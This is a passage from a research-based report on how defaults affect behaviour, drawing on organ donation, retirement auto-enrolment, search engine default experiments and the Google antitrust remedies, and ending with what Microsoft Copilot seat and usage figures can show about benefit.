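Countries with opt-out rules differ from the others in ways that are hard to adjust for. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) compared 26 countries. Ten of the 16 opt-out countries were majority Catholic, compared with two of the 10 opt-in countries, and all five common-law countries had opt-in rules. After adjustment for religion and health spending, opt-out countries had about 6.9 more kidney transplants per million people from deceased donors and 5.0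 fewer from living donors. But only the Netherlands changed its rule during the study period, so nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing countries whose rules stayed the same.

Following the same country over time controls for its lasting differences from other countries, but it leaves few cases to study, and the results depend on which cases are chosen. *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (2024), an earlier version of the work by Güntürkün and colleagues, used data from 33 countries through 2019. It found a significant rise of 2.79 deceased donors per million, more than twice the later estimate.

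Countries also often introduce a new default alongside other reforms, or before them. Spain has the highest donation rate in the world and has had presumed consent since 1979, but Dallacker and colleagues note that its donations began to rise only ten years later, after it had built a network of transplant coordinators. A study comparing Spain with an opt-in country today could easily mistake the coordinators' effect for an effect of the default.

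The role of families may explain more of the disagreement. Dallacker and colleagues cite an analysis in which changing the default alone raised organ recovery by 0% to 5% when doctors respected the family's wishes. All six countries that Güntürkün and colleagues studied let families overrule presumed consent when they first adopted it. A rule like Austria's, which lets doctors act on the record, could have a much larger effect, but recent switches provide little evidence about it.

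The older estimate of 30% is probably too high for a change of default alone. A smaller gain is still possible, because the interval from Güntürkün and colleagues extends to a rise of about 19%, which includes Johnson and Goldstein's 16%. The results from Dallacker and colleagues are less favourable, but their interval may be too narrow if events such as a hospital reform shift a whole country's donation rate at once.

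### What carries over to usage figures

A software company that switches a feature on for everyone can, in a day, double the number of accounts that have it, much as the Dutch register doubled. Whether people benefit depends on later steps that the switch does not change. They need to have a task the feature can help with, notice its output and judge correctly whether to rely on it. A count taken late in this sequence, such as the number of tasks people finished correctly, is better evidence of benefit than the number of accounts, though it still needs a comparison with people who lack the feature.

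The fall in living donors, though its size is uncertain, suggests also checking for changes in behaviour that a new default was not meant to affect. A count of the intended behaviour will miss these changes. For example, a count of people who see a search summary leaves out the web pages they no longer open.

Most people record a decision about organ donation once, if at all, and never find out what follows from it. Someone who uses an AI assistant every day sees the results, so continued use can become good evidence of benefit, unlike an old entry in a donor register. A software default may also affect outcomes more directly, because a donation can require a relative's approval, while people can read a search summary without anyone approving it first.

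The evidence shows that a default can greatly increase recorded consent to organ donation without a similar increase in donations. It cannot show whether people who keep a default are better off, because organ donation mainly benefits others.

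## Retirement savings defaults and what savers gain

A retirement savings default, unlike an organ donation default, mainly affects the person who keeps it. Researchers can follow that person's money for years. Much of the research concerns the American 401(k), a workplace account in which employees invest part of their pay and the employer often matches their contributions. Many employers now use automatic enrolment, in which contributions start unless the employee opts out.

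The best-known study, Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), covers a large health care and insurance company that introduced automatic enrolment for new employees on 1 April 1998. By default, 3% of their pay went into a money market fund, a low-risk investment with low returns. People hired earlier still had to sign up.

Madrian and Shea compared employees hired in the year before automatic enrollment began with those hired in the year after, measuring both groups when they had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. The earlier group had been eligible to join for only three months by then, but a year later its participation had reached only about 49%. Both groups had the same choice of contribution rates and funds, and the same employer match after a year's service.

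### What the clustering shows

Among the later hires, 61% had the company's default plan, which put 3% of their pay, all of it, into the money market fund. Only about 1% of earlier hires had that combination, although any of them could have picked it. The two groups were similar in most respects, so if the later hires had all chosen for themselves, roughly 1% would presumably have picked it too. Nearly everyone with the default plan therefore had it because it was the default. Many of them may have wanted to save, but their contributions are not evidence that this rate and fund suited them.

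The default also lowered the contributions of people who would have joined anyway. If automatic enrolment had only moved non-participants to a 3% contribution rate, about 53% of the later hires would have contributed at that rate. The actual share was 65%, and the difference, 12% of later hires, equals about a third of those who would have joined without automatic enrolment.

Among participants, the average contribution fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. The average for all employees, counting non-participants as zero, rose from about 2.7% to 3.8%. Participation more than doubled but average contributions across all employees rose by about 40%, so a company that reported only participation would have greatly overstated the change in saving.

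Some employees seem to have treated the default as advice. People hired before April 1998 had to pick their own funds whenever they joined the plan. Among them, those who joined after the company introduced automatic enrolment were much more likely to pick the money market fund, the default for newer hires, than those who had joined before. That fund was a questionable choice for a long-term investor, and people hired before April 1998 as a whole put about 70% of their contributions into shares.

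Even so, most participants probably wanted to be in the plan. Among the newest employees, 92% of participants had the default rate and fund, compared with 57% among those who had been there for 15 months, so many people eventually changed something. Yet hardly anyone left the plan after the first month, and people who changed their settings but stayed presumably wanted to save. Among employees hired under the old rules, participation also rose with time at the company. Madrian and Shea conclude that many people had meant to join but kept putting it off. If so, participation was a reasonable guide to whether people wanted to save, though a poor one to whether they got the right plan.

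### From enrolment to retirement wealth

An employee benefits from joining a pension plan only if the contributions add up to a useful sum, the employee keeps the money invested, and the household does not offset the saving by borrowing or drawing down other accounts. Even then, the employee has given up some spending now for more later, which may or may not be a good trade.

In the 2000 version of their paper, Madrian and Shea simulated 20 years of balances. By the fourth year, the average balance was higher under the old opt-in rules, because the people who joined contributed more and earned higher returns. At the 25th percentile, balances were higher under automatic enrolment until the nineteenth year. The simulation assumed that nobody ever changed the default rate or fund, which Madrian and Shea call a worst case.

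*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) replaced most of this guesswork with records from nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in contributions, or both. Choi and colleagues compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before it. They converted each person's balance on leaving the firm into the constant contribution rate that would have produced it at a 5% annual return. They counted the employer's match only if the employee had stayed long enough to keep it, and subtracted any cash withdrawals. For example, someone who contributes 3% of pay, leaves too soon to keep the match and withdraws 42% of the balance has a rate of about 1.7%.

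The table gives the estimated effect on this rate, as a percentage of pay, after adjustment for differences between the two groups of employees.

| What the firm introduced | Projected from the first year | After five years of actual choices and lost matches | After withdrawals as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment (4 firms) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Automatic increases (2 firms) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
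| Both (3 firms) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Average of all nine | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The default's effect shrank partly because people who had to sign up for themselves joined later and raised their contributions over time, which closed much of the gap. The default had done more to make people save earlier than to increase how much they saved.

Fewer people than expected accepted the automatic increases. The first column is based on an acceptance rate of 85%, which comes from earlier research whose data mostly ended before the first increase took effect. In a larger sample of 21 firms, only 43% of employees still working there had their contributions rise on the first scheduled date, and 29% on the third. Acceptance was higher, at about 60%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Using Vanguard's rates raises the final estimates to 0.9% of pay for automatic increases and 1.1% for the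 combination.

The rest of the loss came from job changes. Between 43% and 90% of new employees left these firms within five years, often before they had earned the right to keep the employer's match. On average, people withdrew 42% of their balance as cash when they left. The share was about 9 percentage points higher among people hired under the automatic policies, mostly because more of them had small balances. At the time, an employer could close an account under $1,000 and send the former employee a cheque.

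Among the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, one set the highest default contribution rate, at 5% of pay. Employees hired there under automatic enrolment participated at a higher rate for years than those hired earlier. But they saved no more in the long run, before adjustment for differences between the two groups. Some would have contributed more than 5% without the default.

Nine firms is a small sample, and the long-run estimates assume that people behave in every later job as they did in the one studied. This could make the estimates too high or too low. Choi and colleagues cite work by the economist Taha Choukhmane, who found that people whom one employer had enrolled automatically were less likely to join the next employer's plan if they had to opt in. The average effect is still positive and statistically significant. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment,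 it equals about 19% of what the comparison group saved. A withdrawal can also be worthwhile, because someone between jobs may badly need the money, even after paying income tax and usually a 10% penalty on it.

### Whether people borrow more

Pension records cannot show whether a household has paid for its contributions by borrowing. Most studies of automatic enrolment looked only at retirement accounts because plan providers had no data on workers' other finances, according to *Workers Auto-enrolled in Pensions Save, but also Borrow, More*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

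Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Borrowing to Save?*, linked payroll records to credit reports for civilian employees of the US Army. The Army began to enrol new employees automatically in August 2010, at 3% of pay. The study compared 32,072 people hired in the year before with 26,802 hired in the year after. About four years after hiring, automatic enrolment had raised total contributions by 4.1% of a year's starting salary. Employees had paid only 1.4 percentage points of this themselves, and the government, as their employer, had paid the rest.

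Credit scores hardly changed. Debt other than car loans and first mortgages fell by an estimated 0.6% of salary, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.4% to a rise of 1.2%. This is fairly good evidence against a large rise in expensive borrowing, such as credit card debt. The estimates for car loans and first mortgages are much less certain. Car loans rose by an estimated 1.1% of salary and first mortgages by 2.2%, but neither rise was statistically significant. The interval for mortgages ran from −5.1% to 9.5%, so mortgage borrowing could have risen by more than all the extra pension saving or not risen at all. A larger mortgage usually pays for a house, so it doesn't necessarily make a household poorer.

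A British study, *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024), had a stronger design and a far larger sample, 649,747 people. The law required employers to enrol their staff in a pension automatically, and the regulator staggered the start dates. It assigned firms with 2 to 29 employees a date between June 2015 and April 2017 based on the last two digits of their payroll tax numbers, which are effectively random. The study could therefore compare people whose pensions had started at different times for reasons unrelated to their finances.

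In the revised version of the study, Beshears and colleagues estimate that each extra month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average person's pension savings and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts. Mortgage balances rose by £120 a month as more people took out mortgages. The unsecured debt offset about a fifth of the pension savings. Employers paid about half of those savings and tax relief covered another part, so the new unsecured debt equalled about half of what employees contributed themselves.

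After 41 months of enrolment, the share of people who had fallen six months behind on a debt at some point in the previous six years was 1.6 percentage points lower, and credit scores were slightly higher. Beshears and colleagues could not determine why borrowing rose. Some people may not have noticed that their take-home pay had fallen and kept spending as before. Others may have sensibly decided to spend part of the employer's contribution now, or bought a home. The estimates leave out the 14% of employees who opted out.

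The two studies are compatible because the British estimate for unsecured debt falls within the range consistent with the Army data. Taken together, their results indicate that ordinary borrowing probably does not cancel the gain in pension savings, at least in the first few years.

### Active and passive savers in Denmark

Danish records cover savings both inside and outside retirement accounts, so researchers can see whether pension contributions raise total saving. *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) used about 45 million observations to distinguish two kinds of savers. When an employer pays more into a pension, active savers save less elsewhere, so their total saving stays about the same. Passive savers leave their other pension contributions unchanged. Their total saving rises if they spend less, but not if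 they keep spending as before and let their bank balance fall.

Chetty and colleagues estimated that about 85% of people were passive savers and 15% were active. Beshears and colleagues report that when people moved to an employer whose mandatory pension contribution was higher by 1 percentage point of pay, their total saving rose by about 0.8 points and stayed higher for the next ten years. Most of them must therefore have cut their spending, even though they had not decided to save more.

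Tax subsidies for pension saving raised total saving much less than automatic contributions did. Only active savers responded to the subsidies, which required people to act, and they mainly moved money they already had from one account to another. *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowd-out in Retirement Savings Accounts*, an earlier version of the study by Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, found that active savers had more wealth relative to their income. Automatic contributions thus raised saving among the people who were least prepared for retirement, which shows that a default can have a real effect on people who don't deliberately choose it.

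Danish workers could offset the contributions by saving less elsewhere, but unlike Americans under an opt-out default, they couldn't refuse them. Beshears and colleagues cite a sample of US firms with automatic enrolment where about half of employees had abandoned the default contribution rate within two years. Americans can also take their money out when they change jobs, which most countries with similar pensions make difficult. The Danish figure of 0.8 is therefore probably too high for a default that people can easily leave.

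### Whether more saving makes people better off

Saving more may leave someone with high-interest debt or a low income worse off, but it may leave someone who would otherwise retire in poverty much better off. To estimate the benefit of a default, economists have to compare the saving rate it produces with the best rate for each person, and they need a theory of why people stay with the default.

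In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) built several models of how employees choose a contribution rate, using realistic parameters, and calculated how well off employees would be under different defaults. The models differ in why defaults affect choices, with causes including the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring. In anchoring, people start from the default when judging a suitable rate and adjust too little.

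An employee's reason for staying at a default contribution rate affects whether staying is a good decision. Suppose an employee would be $400 better off contributing 6% of pay than the default 3%, but stays at 3%. If learning about the plan and changing the rate would take time and effort the employee values at $500, staying is the right decision, because changing would leave the employee $100 worse off. If the time and effort are worth only $20 and the employee keeps putting the task off, the employee misses out on a net gain of $380. The pension company's records would show a 3% contribution in both cases.

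The reason people stay with a default also affects which default is best. When opting out takes real effort, a good default suits many people, because it saves them the trouble. When people are just procrastinating, the employer might do better with a default so unattractive that they choose for themselves. That would be a bad policy for people who aren't paying attention at all, since they would keep the default anyway. Anchoring is a harder problem, because if the default changes the contribution rate a person thinks is right, their choices under two defaults conflict, and an evaluator has to decide which to count.

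Bernheim and colleagues found that the best default, the size of the gain and the amount of ambiguity all depend on the model and on which choices count as evidence of welfare. They still found a fairly robust case for setting the default contribution rate at either the highest rate that the employer matches or zero. Most employees would participate under the first default, but participation could be far lower under the second. Participation rates alone therefore cannot establish whether a default benefits savers.

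The same holds for an AI feature that is on by default. People who keep using a default through inattention can still benefit, as passive savers apparently did in Denmark, but they can also end up with something that suits them badly. Researchers studying retirement savings could not tell which had happened from participation rates, so they needed withdrawal records, credit reports and data on total saving.

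### Who sets the default, and for whom

Employers and governments usually introduce pension defaults to help savers. Nest, the pension provider in the British study, has a public service mandate and must accept any employer that wants to use it to meet its legal duty. Evidence also suggests that employers respond to what their staff want. In *Do Employer Pension Contributions Reflect Employee Preferences?*, Fadlon, Laird and Nielsen studied a Danish reform that made one type of pension account less attractive to top-rate taxpayers. Employers promptly cut their contributions to those accounts, with larger cuts where more of their employees were affected.

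An employer can mean well and still choose a poor default. The company that Madrian and Shea studied put new employees' savings by default into a fund that few people had chosen for themselves. Employers generally have little to gain from keeping employees in an unsuitable fund, but they may prefer funds like this one because they fear the consequences if a riskier default loses money.

A software company's interests are more mixed. It may switch on an AI feature because it expects customers to like it, and it could lose customers if the feature annoys them. But it also gains from higher usage figures, which it can show to investors or use to justify a higher subscription price, even when some of the people counted get nothing from the feature. A user who takes a software default as advice therefore has less reason to trust it than an employee has to trust a typical pension default.

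## Experiments with default search engines

Search engines resemble AI assistants more closely than pensions do. People use them every day, usually pay nothing for them and can change the default in a few clicks. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* that Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide and pays $26 billion a year for default positions in browsers and on Android devices. Google attributes its share to quality and says that competition is "only a click away". If Google is right, its usage figures are good evidence that it benefits people. Antitrust authorities argue that the default contracts have protected Google from its rivals.

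To test these explanations, Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey panel, in March and April 2024. A total of 2,354 people installed a browser extension on their desktop or laptop computers. The extension recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The analysis covers the 1,461 who consistently used one search engine and kept the extension to the end. About 96% of them used Google, nearly all in the Chrome browser, where Google is the default. The rest used Microsoft's Bing, mostly in the company's Edge browser, where Bing is the default.

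The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

- The control group (52 people) got instructions on changing browser bookmarks, which have nothing to do with search.
- The active-choice group (149 people) had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got step-by-step help with setting it.
- The default-change group (136 people) could earn $10 by making Bing their default and using it for at least 90% of their searches for two days. After that they got no further instructions about search engines.
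- The paid-trial group (1,059 people) could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make an active choice.

### Most Google users choose Google when asked

Only 1.2% of the Google users in the active-choice group, about two people, chose Bing. If people had been using Google mainly because switching was a nuisance or had never occurred to them, many more should have switched once they were asked to choose and had help. Nearly all the Google users were already using the search engine they thought they preferred. This strongly supports the view that continued use reveals preference, even for a product that is the default for most of its users.

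In the first survey, 56% of Google users said they used Google partly because it was their browser's default. This is compatible with the 1.2% figure, because people who get a product by default might have chosen it anyway.

Bing's usage was a less accurate guide to what its users preferred. When Bing users had to choose a search engine, 14% switched to Google, though this part of the experiment included only 32 Bing users.

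The payments showed how much people's preferences varied in strength. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share of their searches to 31%. At $10 the share was 64%, and at $25 it was only 74%. A count of Google users therefore combines people who care little about losing Google with people who would refuse $25 to give it up for two weeks.

### What happened after the default changed

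In the default-change group, 81% accepted the $10. Among those who kept to the terms, Bing's share was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Yet judging by the active-choice group, hardly any of them would have picked Bing at the start.

At the end, the researchers asked some of the people still using Bing why they had kept it. Of these, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing. The figures were 44% and 35% in an earlier version of the study by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025). These percentages come from a few dozen people at most, so the exact split is uncertain. But Bing's usage figure clearly included both people who had come to prefer it and people who had never got round to switching back.

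In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to the results, 34% of users never reconsider their search engine (95% interval 20% to 41%), and the others have an 82% chance of reconsidering it in any two weeks. The effort of switching has little effect in the model, because removing it in the active-choice group changed little. The evidence for inattention comes mainly from comparing the default-change and paid-trial groups. Both had tried Bing, but only the paid-trial group had to choose afterwards. Bing's share settled at about 40% in the default-change group and 22% in the paid-trial group.

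Only 1.2% of users in the active-choice group switched, even though a third of users pay no attention. Most inattentive Google users also prefer Google, so making them choose changes nothing. Their inattention affects usage only when the default becomes something they don't want. A company therefore can't conclude from a low switching rate under a popular default that its users would leave if the product became worse for them.

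### Learning by using

Search engines are experience goods, meaning that people have to use one to judge its quality, and the default determines which one they use. Among Google users who were paid $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep Bing when the payments ended and they had to pick a search engine again.

People who accept payment to try Bing may have been more open to it from the start, so it is fairer to compare whole groups, including those who refused the offer. In the last week of the experiment, Bing's share was 22% in the paid-trial group and 2.5% in the active-choice group. Because people were randomly assigned to these groups, the trial probably caused most of that gap.

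The trial also raised people's ratings of Bing's overall quality, closing about a third of the gap with Google. Of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said they did so because it was better than they had expected, and 57% because they had got used to it. In both cases people end up valuing the product more than they did, though getting used to a product isn't quite the same as discovering that it is good.

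The gain in value was small for most people. In the model, the typical Chrome user would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks if they hadn't tried it before, and $2.99 if they had. This 21-cent difference could shift many searches only because so many people were almost indifferent between the two search engines. A large change in usage can therefore come from a very small change in benefit.

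Bing users showed no such effect. Google's share afterwards was 16% among those offered $10 to try it, including those who refused, and 18% among those who only had to choose a search engine. Bing users probably knew Google well already.

A default can thus create an informed preference or prevent one from forming. Google users who had never tried Bing underestimated it, and they had little reason to try it while Google remained their default.

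### Usage and benefit can move in opposite directions

Allcott and colleagues used the model to simulate other arrangements across the American desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only search engines. The table shows their estimates of how each arrangement would change consumer surplus, the monetary value of what people gain from the search engine they use, compared with the present arrangement.

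| Simulated arrangement | Google's share | Bing's share | Change in consumer surplus per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 88.9% | 11.1% | – |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | 10.9% | +$5.47 |
| Only Chrome users make an active choice | 87.6% | 12.4% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1% | 49.9% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% | 25.9% | +$0.06 |
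| Everyone is attentive, knows both products and can switch without effort | 75.8% | 24.2% | +$5.92 |

Making Bing the default everywhere would more than quadruple its share and leave the average person about $73 a year worse off. Microsoft could truthfully report a large rise in use. The loss would fall on Chrome users who never reconsider their search engine. They would lose an average of roughly $250 a year each, because many of them would keep using one they like less.

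By contrast, when everyone makes an active choice, market shares hardly move, but people gain $5.47 each on average, nearly as much as if every obstacle to a good choice disappeared. Some Edge users switch to Google and gain a lot, while a similar number of Chrome users switch from Google to Bing, so the total shares don't show the benefit.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on how much the keenest Google users value Google. The highest payment offered was $25, so Allcott and colleagues assumed that nobody's preference was worth more than that per two weeks. If the limit is raised to $50, the loss from making Bing the default grows to about $110 a year. The simulations leave out any benefits that stronger competition might eventually bring, such as better search engines or cheaper advertising.

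The two-default model can also be far off when people learn by using a product, as it is in the simulated figures. In Chrome, 98.7% of people use Google when it is the default, and 54.2% would use it if Bing were the default. From these figures, Goldin and Reck's formula would estimate that about 98% of consistent choosers prefer Google, but only 82% of people who have used both search engines do. The default changes which search engine 44.5% of people use, and about 10 percentage points of that comes from people who would prefer Bing if they had tried it.

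Another part of the experiment made Bing worse on purpose. For half of the people offered $10, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page without notifying them. Those who accepted the offer clicked the top result much less often and gave Bing lower ratings than people who saw the normal order. But Bing's share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the data are consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

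People with the $10 offer also did more searches a day during the trial, perhaps because the search engine suited them less well and they needed more attempts to find what they wanted. The offer required at least 20 searches, which could also explain some of the rise.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

The experiment covered only computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. The participants were younger and better educated than American adults overall, and people who take surveys for money may respond more strongly to a $10 offer. The researchers also couldn't change anyone's default automatically. People in the default-change group had just learned how to change it themselves, so even more people might stay with an ordinary default.

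Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, one had done litigation consulting for Google, and Microsoft supplied data from Bing. The researchers registered their main analyses before collecting the data, which limits how much these ties could have influenced the results.

The experiment measured what people prefer after using both products, which is one way of defining benefit. It did not test whether they found correct answers or saved time.

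*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that also covers iPhones, where the researchers can change the default automatically. Some participants choose from a list of search engines, which puts Google last for one group and omits it for another. Others have their default set to DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine. The researchers track participants' opinions of each search engine as well as their searches, so the results should show whether trying a rival changes people's minds on phones too. They were still collecting data when they described the design.

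### Defaults that people reject

Some defaults have little effect on which product people use. The legal scholar Omar Vásquez Duque ran an experiment, described in ProMarket, in which people could win a bonus for answering trivia questions correctly by searching online. Half chose a search engine, and the other half started with one he assigned at random. He found a default effect of close to 50% for every search engine except Google, and of around 30% for weather apps. Google had none, because most people picked it when they had to choose and kept it when they started with it.

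The size of a default effect therefore depends on what people would otherwise have picked. Making a product the default adds little to its usage if nearly everyone already wants it, but can add a lot if the product is weaker. These effects are probably larger than they would be in everyday use, because most people had little reason to switch during a short quiz.

Trying an unfamiliar search engine did not always improve people's opinion of it. In *The Anticompetitive Stickiness of Default Applications*, Vásquez Duque reports that people rated Bing much higher after using it, but Yahoo did not see the same improvement, although both used the same search algorithm. He suggests that defaults may last only if people consider them high quality.

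The Firefox browser made Yahoo its default search engine in the United States in December 2014, and Yahoo's share of desktop searches rose by about 2 percentage points. A year later the gain had disappeared, according to Vásquez Duque's *Monopolization by Exploiting People's Inertia?*. If most users had been permanently inattentive, the gain would have lasted much longer.

He also cites Google's figure that 91% of searches on Windows computers go through Google, although Microsoft's preinstalled browsers use Bing by default. This is good evidence that many people will go to some trouble to avoid a default they dislike. But many of them switch by installing Chrome, which gives them Google by default. In the simulations by Allcott and colleagues, only about 22% of people who stay with Edge use Google, and that share would rise to 34% if they all had to choose a search engine.

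### Choice screens

European regulators have tried to weaken defaults with choice screens, which make people pick a search engine or browser from a list, typically when they first use a device or app. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) found that Google's share fell by less than 1 percentage point after interventions in the European Economic Area, but by more than 10 points after interventions in Russia and Turkey.

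The larger effects came from more than choice screens. Vásquez Duque (2025) points out in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* that Turkey had no choice screen. The country stopped Google from requiring phone makers to install its search engine exclusively, and Huawei then made the Russian search engine Yandex its default. Russia used a choice screen but also ended Google's exclusive contracts, and the only alternatives on the list were Yandex and another Russian company, Mail.ru. Changing the default seems to move far more people than asking them to choose, as it did in the American experiment.

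Vásquez Duque also studied the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which since March 2024 has required large technology companies to show choice screens. He used trends in other rich countries to estimate what would have happened without the law. Google's share of mobile searches was about 0.56 percentage points lower than this estimate (95% interval 0.39 to 0.71), and Chrome's share of browser use was 1.8 points lower. An earlier European choice screen, for browsers on Windows, had reduced the share of Microsoft's Internet Explorer by about 2 points.

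He concludes that choice screens change the behaviour of no more than about 2% of the people who see them. The data don't quite support this, because they cover the whole market, including many people who keep a phone for years and may not have seen a choice screen yet. The effect on market shares was largest in June 2024 rather than in March, perhaps because phones with the new screens took time to reach customers. Some critics also allege that companies have not fully complied.

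Still, the American experiment found much the same result when it required everyone in one group to choose. A choice screen asks people to compare a product they know with others they may never have tried. If most pick the familiar one, they may be satisfied with it, or they may not know that they would prefer another. The simulated policy of having people use Bing for two weeks before choosing addresses this problem, but regulators would find such a trial hard to impose.

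### The Google search case and AI assistants

In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. According to *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the court found Google's exclusive arrangements unlawful and sought to open up the distribution and scale advantages Google had built with them. Allcott and colleagues note that the court also cited internal Google experiments indicating that the company could make its search results considerably worse without losing much revenue. This fits their own finding about reversed results and is another reason to doubt that steady use shows a product's quality has not changed.

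The ruling doesn't mean that people would rather use another search engine. Antitrust law protects competition, and a contract can harm competition even if it gives most people the product they would have chosen. Vásquez Duque thinks most Apple customers prefer Google, but he considers Google's payments to Apple illegal, mainly because they discourage Apple from building its own search engine.

Generative AI was almost absent from the market when the case began in 2020, but the remedies cover it. The court's September 2025 opinion (reproduced in Picker, 2025, *Antitrust*) restricts contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini AI assistant app. Google may not make payments depend on a partner keeping any of these products for more than a year, or make payment for placing one depend on the partner also placing another. It also may not stop partners from distributing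 rival search engines, browsers or generative AI products. The court did not require Google to sell Chrome.

The court entered its final judgment on 5 December 2025, and it runs for six years. Every year, Google must renegotiate any contract that makes its search engine or AI app a default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). May (2025) reports in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* that the judge refused the looser terms Google had proposed for generative AI.

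Google can still pay to be the default, and Search Engine Land's *Judge limits Google's default search deals to one year* predicts little effect on its dominance. Kandula and colleagues also think the remedies do little about Google's position as the default. The court also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing access to all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%, but barely change how many people use Bing. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

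Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October Google asked the court to throw out the monopoly ruling, arguing that it had competed on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

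Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025), in *preset defaults*, expect default contracts to spread to chatbots. If a phone maker replaced Gemini with a rival assistant when a one-year contract ended, both companies' usage figures could change within weeks even though neither product had become better or worse. Researchers could compare usage before and after the switch to estimate how much of it came from the default. They could then ask people who had used both assistants to choose between them, which would help separate those who had come to prefer the new one from those who had merely kept it.

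## Usage figures for AI features that are on by default

The search engine researchers could separate preference from inertia because they changed people's defaults themselves. Outsiders can't do this with most AI products, so they have to rely on the figures companies publish, which usually describe use under a single default. How much these figures show about benefit depends on what the company counts and how the people counted got the product.

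### Copilot seats at work

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Businesses can add Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside these programs, for $30 per user a month or less. In January 2026 Microsoft gave its first count of paid Copilot seats, 15 million among 450 million commercial subscribers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). It reported more than 20 million on its April earnings call (Microsoft, 2026) and more than 30 million on its July call (Microsoft, 2026). It gave no new Copilot user numbers in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) put all paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million that month, so about 6% of them had Copilot if the July count still held.

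The count of paid seats includes seats that nobody uses. It leaves out home subscribers and employees who use only Copilot Chat, which Microsoft includes in business subscriptions at no extra charge. Microsoft says there are "multiples more" of these people than paid seats.

The 3.3% is a share of all business subscribers, including those who have never opened Copilot in any form. If there were three users of the free version for every paid seat, a quarter of all Copilot users would have had a paid licence. A firm that benefits from Copilot may still decline to buy seats because the free version is good enough, or because the paid one is worth $20 a month to it and costs $30. In January some commentators took the low share of paid seats as a bad sign. TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot* contrasted it with chief executive Satya Nadella's description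 of Copilot as "a true daily habit". The number of paid seats then doubled in six months.

An employer's purchase of Copilot is reasonable evidence that managers expected it to be worth the price, because the employer can run a trial first and drop the seats when the contract ends. But the employees who receive Copilot didn't choose it, so for them it is a default.

A few organisations' decisions can add a very large number of seats. Accenture alone had more than 740,000 in April, nearly 4% of the total. In July Microsoft named 13 organisations, including NHS England, KPMG and HSBC, whose large purchases or rollouts together cover roughly 1.6 million people. NHS England decided to give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial that, according to Microsoft, saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. A decision based on a trial is better evidence of benefit to users than one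 made because competitors were buying, but both add to the seat count in the same way.

Employers and employees may also benefit differently. If Copilot halves the time it takes to write a report, the employee might go home earlier or might have to write twice as many reports. In the second case, the employer gains but the employee may not.

Bundling further complicates the count of paid Copilot seats. In 2026 Microsoft introduced a package called E7, which combines Copilot with security products and tools for managing AI agents. Customers bought millions of E7 seats within two months, and the accounting firm EY deployed the package to 400,000 employees. If Microsoft counts E7 seats as paid Copilot seats, some of the growth may come from customers who mainly wanted the rest of the package. The share of customers who renew Copilot when they can drop it without losing other products would be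 much better evidence of its value to employers.

### How much employees use Copilot

Microsoft's stronger argument is that people who have Copilot are using it more. The table shows what the company reported on four earnings calls in 2026.

| Call | Paid seats | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| January | 15 million | Daily users up tenfold in a year; conversations per user doubled |
| April | Over 20 million | Queries per user up nearly 20% in a quarter; weekly engagement level with Outlook |
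| July | Over 30 million | Conversations per user nearly doubled in a year; weekly engagement on a par with Outlook and Teams |
| October | No new figure | Daily users up nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year |

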